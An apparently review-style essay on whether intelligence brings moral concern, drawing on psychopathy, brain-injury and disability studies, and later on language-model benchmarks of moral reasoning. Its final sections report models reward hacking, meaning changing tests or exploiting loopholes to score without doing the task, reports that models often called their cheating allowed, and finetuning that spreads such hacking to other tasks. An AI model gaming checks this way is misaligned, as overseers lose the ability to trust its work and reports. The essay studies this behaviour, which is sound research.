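Tests of planning also give Kennett and Maibom little support. Rodriguez and colleagues found that none of the four facets of psychopathy reliably predicted scores on a planning test in which the men built towers. Men with longer antisocial histories were slightly worse at holding back automatic responses. Charming, manipulative men were slightly better at this and at thinking of words. With the other facets held constant, a man one standard deviation above average in charm and manipulation would score about a third of a standard deviation higher on the word test than a man who was average in both. Callousness did not reliably predict any of the scores.

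*Examining Associations Between Psychopathic Traits and Executive Functions in Incarcerated Violent Offenders* reports that, among 214 men, those who lived more impulsively and irresponsibly spent less time thinking before they began a planning task. This looks more like Stanovich's failure to stop and think than an inability to plan. But in all these tests the examiner supplies the goal and the task takes only minutes, so none of them requires a person to choose his own goal and keep to it for years, as Kennett's would-be athlete must.

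### Do psychopaths examine their goals?

Kennett thinks that a rational agent must be able to ask whether a desire is a good reason to act, and be guided by the answer. If psychopaths cannot do this, they lack goal reflection as well as moral concern. Psychopaths with high IQs would still show that a high IQ does not guarantee moral concern, but they could not show that someone can reflect on their goals and remain unconcerned. The man who robbed the petrol station for beer may be one of Frankfurt's wantons, who never ask whether they want to act on their desires.

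Wonderly notes that a person who fails to reflect may have the capacity to reflect but not use it. The anecdotes cannot show whether psychopaths lack this capacity or don't use it, and the standard tests of planning and self-control do not include questions about whether a person's goals are worth having.

Researchers would learn more from people who are callous but patient, like the adviser, but such people may not reach the cut-off for psychopathy on Hare's checklist. Studies of people above the cut-off are likely to find poor planning, because impulsiveness and irresponsibility add to the score.

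Kennett and Steve Matthews doubt that anyone without moral concern is thoroughly rational. In their view, the abilities that let people keep to a long-term plan also make them responsive to moral claims. Kennett points out that children start to reflect and to control themselves at about the age when they begin to tell moral rules from conventions. That is weak evidence, because children also develop unrelated abilities, such as hopping, at about that age.

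Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, defends rationalism differently. He suggests that feelings are part of how people respond to reasons, so someone who feels nothing for a victim may be failing to respond to a reason. Maibom makes a similar point about fear. If a child learns less from punishment because they feel little fear, an emotional weakness has damaged their ability to learn, which is a rational ability. These replies may save rationalism, but they give little reason to hope that intelligence will bring morality with it, because the kind of reason that morality needs would then include feelings that IQ tests do not measure.

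*On Rational Amoralists* argues that calling amoral people irrational is either false or conceptually problematic. If "irrational" means bad at achieving one's own goals, the word describes some psychopaths in some situations but not the adviser. If it means indifferent to moral reasons, calling her irrational only repeats that she is amoral.

### Brain injuries in adults

Injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes, can change people's behaviour while leaving their intelligence intact. The best-known patient, E.V.R., was a successful accountant until surgeons removed a tumour there when he was 35. His IQ afterwards was still in the superior range, which begins at 120. In an interview about Kohlberg's dilemmas, he reasoned between stages 4 and 5, as high as most educated adults. Yet he went bankrupt, could not keep a job and divorced twice.

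By the end of the 1990s, neurologists at the University of Iowa had studied more than 25 people with similar injuries. These patients usually remember moral rules and social conventions, and can solve social problems that an examiner describes to them. They seldom steal or attack anyone, and most often harm themselves, so they are poor examples of intelligence without moral concern. They seem to have difficulty acting on what they know, whether it concerns their own interests or other people's.

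Jurjako and Malatesti describe an experiment that makes this especially clear. Patients learned which of two choices earned points, and then the experimenters swapped the choices. Many patients noticed at once, saying things like "they've switched!", but kept making the old choice. Some told themselves what to do and still failed to do it. These patients cannot have missed the information, as psychopathic card players might have.

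The moral judgement of patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is not completely normal either. *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent* (Young, Bechara and colleagues, 2010) found that these patients judged failed attempts to harm someone, including attempted murder, more leniently than other people did. They may need an emotional reaction to condemn an act that did no harm, and the intention alone may not produce one.

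### Brain injuries in infancy

In 1999 the Iowa neurologists described two young adults with damage to the front of the brain from before they were 16 months old. A vehicle had run over the first, a woman of 20, when she was 15 months old. The second, a man of 23, had had a tumour removed at three months. Both seemed to recover well. Their test results as adults included these percentiles (a percentile of 37 means doing better than 37 per cent of people):

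| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 37 | 63 |
| Verbal reasoning | 37 | 25 |
| Arithmetic | 37 | 63 |
| Arranging blocks to match a pattern | 75 | 75 |
| Reading | 86 | 63 |
| Planning puzzle, fifth attempt | 1 | 1 |

The woman's parents first noticed a problem when she was three, because scolding and punishment had little effect on her. As she grew up, she lied constantly, stole from her family and shops, and hit people. Her teachers thought her intelligent. When she had a baby, she was dangerously insensitive to its needs. The man ran up large debts, stole in badly planned ways, sometimes assaulted people and ignored his child. Neither showed any guilt.

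Unlike E.V.R., these two also reasoned poorly about morality. When given dilemmas, they thought mostly about how to avoid punishment, as children of about ten typically do. The researchers suggest that people injured as adults have already learned moral rules and can still recite them, while these two may never have learned them. Both had attentive, college-educated parents and well-behaved siblings, so upbringing is an unlikely explanation. Children who lose the brain's language areas at that age often recover much more of the lost ability.

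These cases show that a person can score normally on intelligence tests and still lack ordinary moral reasoning. But two people are a small sample, and both were also very bad at planning. Their wrongdoing was impulsive and very easy to detect, unlike the calculated aggression of many psychopaths, so neither resembles the adviser.

A later study supports the same conclusion. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* describes patients who more often approved of breaking moral rules or hurting others for their own benefit. One of them, injured in early childhood, saw nothing wrong with lying on a CV or harming an annoying boss.

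### Moral judgements in name only

Moral internalists hold that sincere moral judgement involves motivation, so many of them say that a psychopath who calls an assault wrong but feels no motivation to refrain from it is not really making a moral judgement. On their view, he means only that other people call it wrong, much as an atheist can say which foods a religion regards as unclean.

Kennett and Cordelia Fine cite psychopaths' odd use of moral words and their trouble with the moral/conventional task as evidence for this view. This evidence is too mixed to show whether the view is right, so psychopathy neither refutes nor supports internalism.

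People injured as adults are harder for internalists to dismiss, and Adina Roskies used such cases as evidence against internalism in 2003. These people had made sincere moral judgements for decades, and it would be odd if the injury changed what they meant by "wrong" but not what they meant by other words. An internalist can answer that they still have some moral motivation, since few of them become thieves or attack people.

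The philosopher Michael Smith defends the weaker internalism, which makes an exception for people who are practically irrational. A patient who says that the choices have switched but still makes the old choice seems practically irrational, so Smith can accept such cases. He could probably also accept the case of the man who wanted beer. The adviser would be a more serious problem for him because she pursues her goals efficiently.

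### Concern without high ability

A double dissociation also requires people who do badly on tests of ability but care about others. Nichols remarks that many people with severe cognitive disabilities pass the moral/conventional task, but this is only partly relevant because passing requires judgement rather than concern for others.

Connie Kasari and colleagues came closer in 2003, when they studied children with Down syndrome, which usually lowers IQ considerably. When an adult pretended to be hurt, these children looked at her more and offered more comfort than other children. But they were less likely to say they shared the feelings of characters in stories. That may mean they feel less of other people's emotions than their kindness suggests, or that stories are harder to follow than someone who seems hurt in the same room.

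Autism provides evidence about a narrower ability, working out what other people think. In 1996 James Blair gave the moral/conventional task to autistic children, and even those who could not work out that a person might hold a false belief distinguished moral rules from conventions. The autistic boys whom Jones and colleagues studied reported ordinary concern for victims. Kennett has argued from autism that respect for reasons makes people moral more than empathy does. The evidence does not require that conclusion, because a boy who is slow to realise that his sister is upset may be as troubled as anyone once he does.

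The double dissociation between IQ and moral concern is reasonably complete. Some people have an average or higher IQ and little concern, and others have a low IQ and plenty of concern. But the two halves rest on different kinds of evidence. Hare's checklist draws on interviews and files about a man's whole life, while Kasari and colleagues watched how children reacted to an adult in the room. The case would be stronger if both groups took the same test of concern. For the dissociation between mind-reading and concern, Jones and colleagues gave both of their groups the same tests, but the differences in mind-reading were small.

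Concern for others also seems able to exist without moral reasoning, since toddlers will comfort a crying parent years before they could discuss whether Heinz should steal the drug. The case for moral reasoning without concern depends on psychopaths who understand what is wrong with hurting people, and researchers have not yet established how many psychopaths do.

Goal reflection and concern for others are even harder to separate. Plenty of kind people never question what they are living for, but researchers have not documented anyone who has examined her own goals carefully and still doesn't care about other people. The adviser might be such a person, but she is hypothetical.

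## Capability and moral reasoning in language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, offer a second way to test whether ability brings moral reasoning or moral concern with it. Researchers can give a model thousands of questions on mathematics, law and ethics, then see what it does when it has a chance to cheat. They can also train the same model a little more, which nobody could do with the adviser, and see whether its conduct changes while its abilities stay much the same.

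One drawback is that companies train their models to discuss ethics in an acceptable way. Models also learn from much the same text, so they resemble one another more than unrelated people do, and models from the same company are especially similar. A sample of ten models from three companies is therefore closer to three independent cases than to ten.

### One general factor or several?

Researchers test language models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, and can run a factor analysis on the scores, with models in place of people. They usually find a large general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a share of almost 70 per cent, although a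 comparison with random data allowed up to three factors.

Progress over time probably inflates these shares, as with the 19 models that Krakauer analysed together. He therefore analysed models from different periods separately, using four benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and coding. The first factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, 80 per cent among seven from the next few months, and 64 per cent among four released from September 2024 onwards. He suggests that models trained to reason at length were starting to differ from models that mostly recall what they have learned. Four models are far too few to establish this, since one unusual score could change the result.

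*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an analysis of 29 earlier models that found three factors: language modelling, comprehension and reasoning. Comprehension correlated at .51 with reasoning and .43 with language modelling, so a general factor could sit above all three, as g does in the hierarchy of human abilities.

Creativity may also be partly distinct from general ability. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports one factor behind 83 models' scores in six creative domains. The factor remained after the researchers controlled for scores on a letter-puzzle test of fluid intelligence. But a single puzzle test is an imperfect measure of general ability, which could still largely explain the remaining factor.

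A general factor among models need not come from a single reasoning mechanism. It could arise because a company that spends more on computing power and better training text will probably get a model that is better at nearly everything. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac found a general factor in 591 models and concluded that the benchmarks measured achievement, which is closer to crystallized than to fluid intelligence.

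Krakauer's benchmarks include no moral test, so his analysis could not have found a moral factor. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, list moral reasoning among 14 domains of model ability and suggest that it builds on the ability to work out what others believe. But they took the list from research on human thinking, not from models' scores. Researchers have to test directly whether moral reasoning correlates with other abilities in models.

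### Scoring the reasoning instead of the verdict

*MoReBench* (2025) is a test made up of 1,000 moral dilemmas. In one, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show they care, and the user asks whether to eat it anyway. In another, an AI agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

For the test, 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote criteria for good reasoning about each dilemma, with at least 20 per dilemma and 23,018 in all. The test doesn't treat either choice as correct. The criteria cover whether the model identifies what matters, reasons clearly, weighs conflicting considerations logically, gives useful guidance and avoids harmful advice. Each has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed each dilemma's criteria.

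Another AI model then judges which criteria a piece of reasoning meets. Reasoning that meets every desirable criterion and no undesirable one gets full marks. The researchers mainly scored "thinking traces", the text a model produces while working towards its answer. When a company kept that text private, they scored a summary of it instead.

On average, the 14 models satisfied 81 per cent of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but only 48 per cent of those for weighing considerations logically. In a case about AI chess tutors, for example, one of Google's Gemini models missed that students who relied on the tutor might think less for themselves and so play worse in their next tournament.

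The researchers compared the scores with results from a general reasoning exam, a mathematics test, a coding test and a ranking based on users' preferences. The correlations ranged from −.25 to .22, and the researchers concluded that these measures cannot predict moral reasoning.

Fourteen models are too few to support that conclusion. Even if the models were an independent sample, an observed correlation of .22 would be compatible with a true one anywhere from about −.35 to .67. The models were also all recent and fairly capable, which could have weakened the correlations.

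The moral scores may not be very stable either. Scores for models' thinking traces correlated at only .21 with scores for their final answers. Longer traces also have more chances to meet a criterion. Before correcting for length, the largest model never scored highest in its family. After a crude correction that halves the score of a trace twice as long, it scored highest in four of the five families. *MoReBench* therefore gives some evidence against a very close tie between moral reasoning and other abilities, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

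### Asking models to write the criteria

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that *MoReBench* makes models look worse than they are. The philosophers had listed everything a good analysis might mention, but the models had to write an analysis, and a coherent analysis leaves things out. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write criteria for each dilemma, as the philosophers had.

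For a sample of 100 dilemmas, three leading models wrote criteria that captured 84 to 89 per cent of what the philosophers had listed. Their ordinary analyses had scored 68 to 72 per cent. Four much smaller models wrote criteria that captured 81 to 86 per cent, although their analyses had scored below 60 per cent.

Zhu and Lazar also thought many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific. Some tested two things at once, such as whether a proposal was both suitable and humane. They had one AI model rewrite the criteria that broke *MoReBench*'s own instructions, and another check the changes. The rewriting changed 44 per cent of the criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

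The rise is hard to interpret, because less specific criteria will raise the scores of good and bad answers alike. On the rewritten test, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, higher than the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 at 84.2. Either small models reason about these cases as well as large ones, or the new criteria are too easy to reveal the difference.

The experiment is better evidence that models can list morally relevant considerations about as well as experts. Even that conclusion depends on an AI judge, which might give credit for generic points such as "consider everyone affected". Researchers could test for this by measuring how much of the philosophers' list for one dilemma is covered by the criteria a model wrote for a different dilemma.

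Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that they did not test whether a recommendation follows from the reasons given for it. They also say that a score of 60 per cent on the original test can't be interpreted without knowing how people would score. *MoReBench* includes a small comparison with people, in which two groups of experts each wrote answers of about 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas. The answers were meant to be of high quality, but the two groups averaged .53 and .55, where a perfect answer would score 1. A middling score may therefore reflect the length of the list of criteria more than the quality of the reasoning.

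### High stages from 13 models

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) applied Kohlberg's stages to 13 models. They presented six dilemmas, including the Heinz story, in three ways: as a plain question, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. An AI judge placed 86 per cent of the answers at stages 5 and 6, compared with roughly 20 per cent for people. Every model averaged between stages 5 and 6.

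Larger models tended to reach slightly higher stages, with a correlation of .52 between size and average stage. Kasat and colleagues describe this as statistically significant, but with 13 models a correlation has to reach about .56 to pass the usual two-sided test. Another of their analyses, which grouped the models by size, overstates its sample size by treating 234 results as separate observations. Those results come from the same 13 models, each facing six dilemmas in three ways.

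This sample of models is large enough to show that answers in the style of stages 5 and 6 are common, even among small models, but too small to show how closely moral reasoning follows ability. That relationship is especially hard to measure when several of the models come from the same company and size is only a rough guide to ability.

Kasat and colleagues suspect that training has taught the models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself, which they call "moral ventriloquism". Companies often train models on human ratings of their answers, and raters tend to reward talk of rights and dignity. Some models also gave high-stage reasons for choices that the judge placed at stage 3 or 4. This is weaker evidence of incoherence than it sounds, because in Kohlberg's scheme people at different stages can make the same choice.

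They also note that each model reasoned at nearly the same stage in every dilemma, and take this as a sign that the models were not responding to the problem. But a human philosopher might appeal to quite different principles about a lifeboat and a broken promise. The researchers acknowledge that showing what produces the answers would require looking inside the models.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) examined the internal activity of three fairly small models that had been trained only to predict text, not yet in how to behave. Simple classifiers applied to this activity could identify sentences about harm, fairness, loyalty and other moral themes, and each theme had its own pattern. In the one model tracked during training, this structure appeared early. Some moral knowledge thus seems to come from ordinary text, before any training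 that rewards moral-sounding answers. But a model can distinguish cruelty from disloyalty without reasoning well about either or tending to avoid them.

### What models do when they can cheat

An essay on honesty is poor evidence that its writer, whether a person or a model, behaves honestly. Several groups have therefore measured "reward hacking", in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. For instance, a model asked to fix a program might change the test that checks the fix.

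In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on this and other risks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these cheating rates across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
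| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

CheatBench, another test, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, showed a similar pattern. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating rates of 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 75 per cent for Gemini and 78 per cent for Grok. OpenAI and Anthropic also make the models that do best at the freelance jobs the Center uses to measure practical ability. These results alone don't establish that more capable models are more honest.

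Comparing models from different companies can mislead, because the companies also train their models differently. Suppose one company's two models score 80 and 90 on ability and cheat in 2 and 4 per cent of runs, while another's score 60 and 70 and cheat in 50 and 60 per cent (all invented figures). Abler models tend to cheat less across the four, even though the abler model at each company cheats more than the other.

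Training can directly teach a model to cheat. Gray Swan explains that a model rewarded for passing a check during reinforcement learning may learn to pass it without doing the work (quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*). Developers try to detect and prevent this during training, according to the American standards agency NIST, and some may try harder or do it better than others. The UK government's AI Security Institute says that cheating is substantially shaped by the details of training "and not just raw capability" (quoted in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*).

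Comparing models from one company removes some of these differences, though successive versions can still differ in training. The institute ran each model 475 times on cybersecurity tasks with explicit limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists cheating rates of 14.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 11.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Differences that small could easily be due to chance, so there is no clear trend from one version to the next.

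The institute (AISI) also asked models about their attempts to cheat. The models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time, and often said it was allowed. The adviser, by contrast, readily agrees that fraud is wrong. AISI thinks some models may have misunderstood the rules, in which case the cheating would reflect poor judgement about the task rather than indifference to honesty.

### Changing conduct without changing the model's size or design

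A cleaner test is to start with one model and change only its training. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes such an experiment. The researchers assembled 8,993 tasks that varied in how much harm a reward hack would do and whether anyone was overseeing the model. After further training on hacks that did only minor harm, a model exploited loopholes far more often in other tasks as well.

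The model's design and original training text were the same, so neither can explain the change in its conduct. Further training of this kind usually preserves most abilities but can damage some. Scores in mathematics and coding from before and after the training would show whether general ability had stayed the same.

Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, point to growing evidence that more capable models agree more closely with people's moral intuitions. They attribute this mostly to deliberate safety training, and say that highly capable models without such training, or with its effects removed, do not show the same agreement. If so, the correlation reflects how companies choose to train their most capable models, and is consistent with the orthogonality thesis.

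### What people infer from a clever machine

People who use these systems may see the connection differently. Myers and Everett ran nine preregistered studies with about 3,900 people in total. In one, British participants read that experts had rated either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI as very high or very low in intelligence. Participants judged both Tom and OmegaAI to be more moral when the rating was high.

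In another study, participants rated the morality of an unintelligent Tom or OmegaAI, then did so again after reading that a breakthrough had made him or it extremely intelligent. On a seven-point scale, morality ratings rose by about 0.2 points for Tom and 1.1 for OmegaAI.

"Moral" could mean good at understanding moral rules, and it is reasonable to expect a more intelligent mind to understand them better. In a later study, Myers and Everett therefore defined intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. They asked separately about moral competence, such as predicting which actions will have bad outcomes, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm. After the breakthrough, ratings of competence rose by about 2.4 points for both Tom and OmegaAI, and ratings of motivation rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI.

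Participants thus expected a machine that was better at achieving its goals to have morally better goals. Evidence from people gives little support to that inference, since IQ barely predicts psychopathy. Participants may have assumed that any company able to build such a machine would also train it to behave well. That assumption would often be right at present, but wrong for a capable model that someone released without safety training.

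Participants trusted OmegaAI more when it became more intelligent, but they did not think it was any less dangerous.
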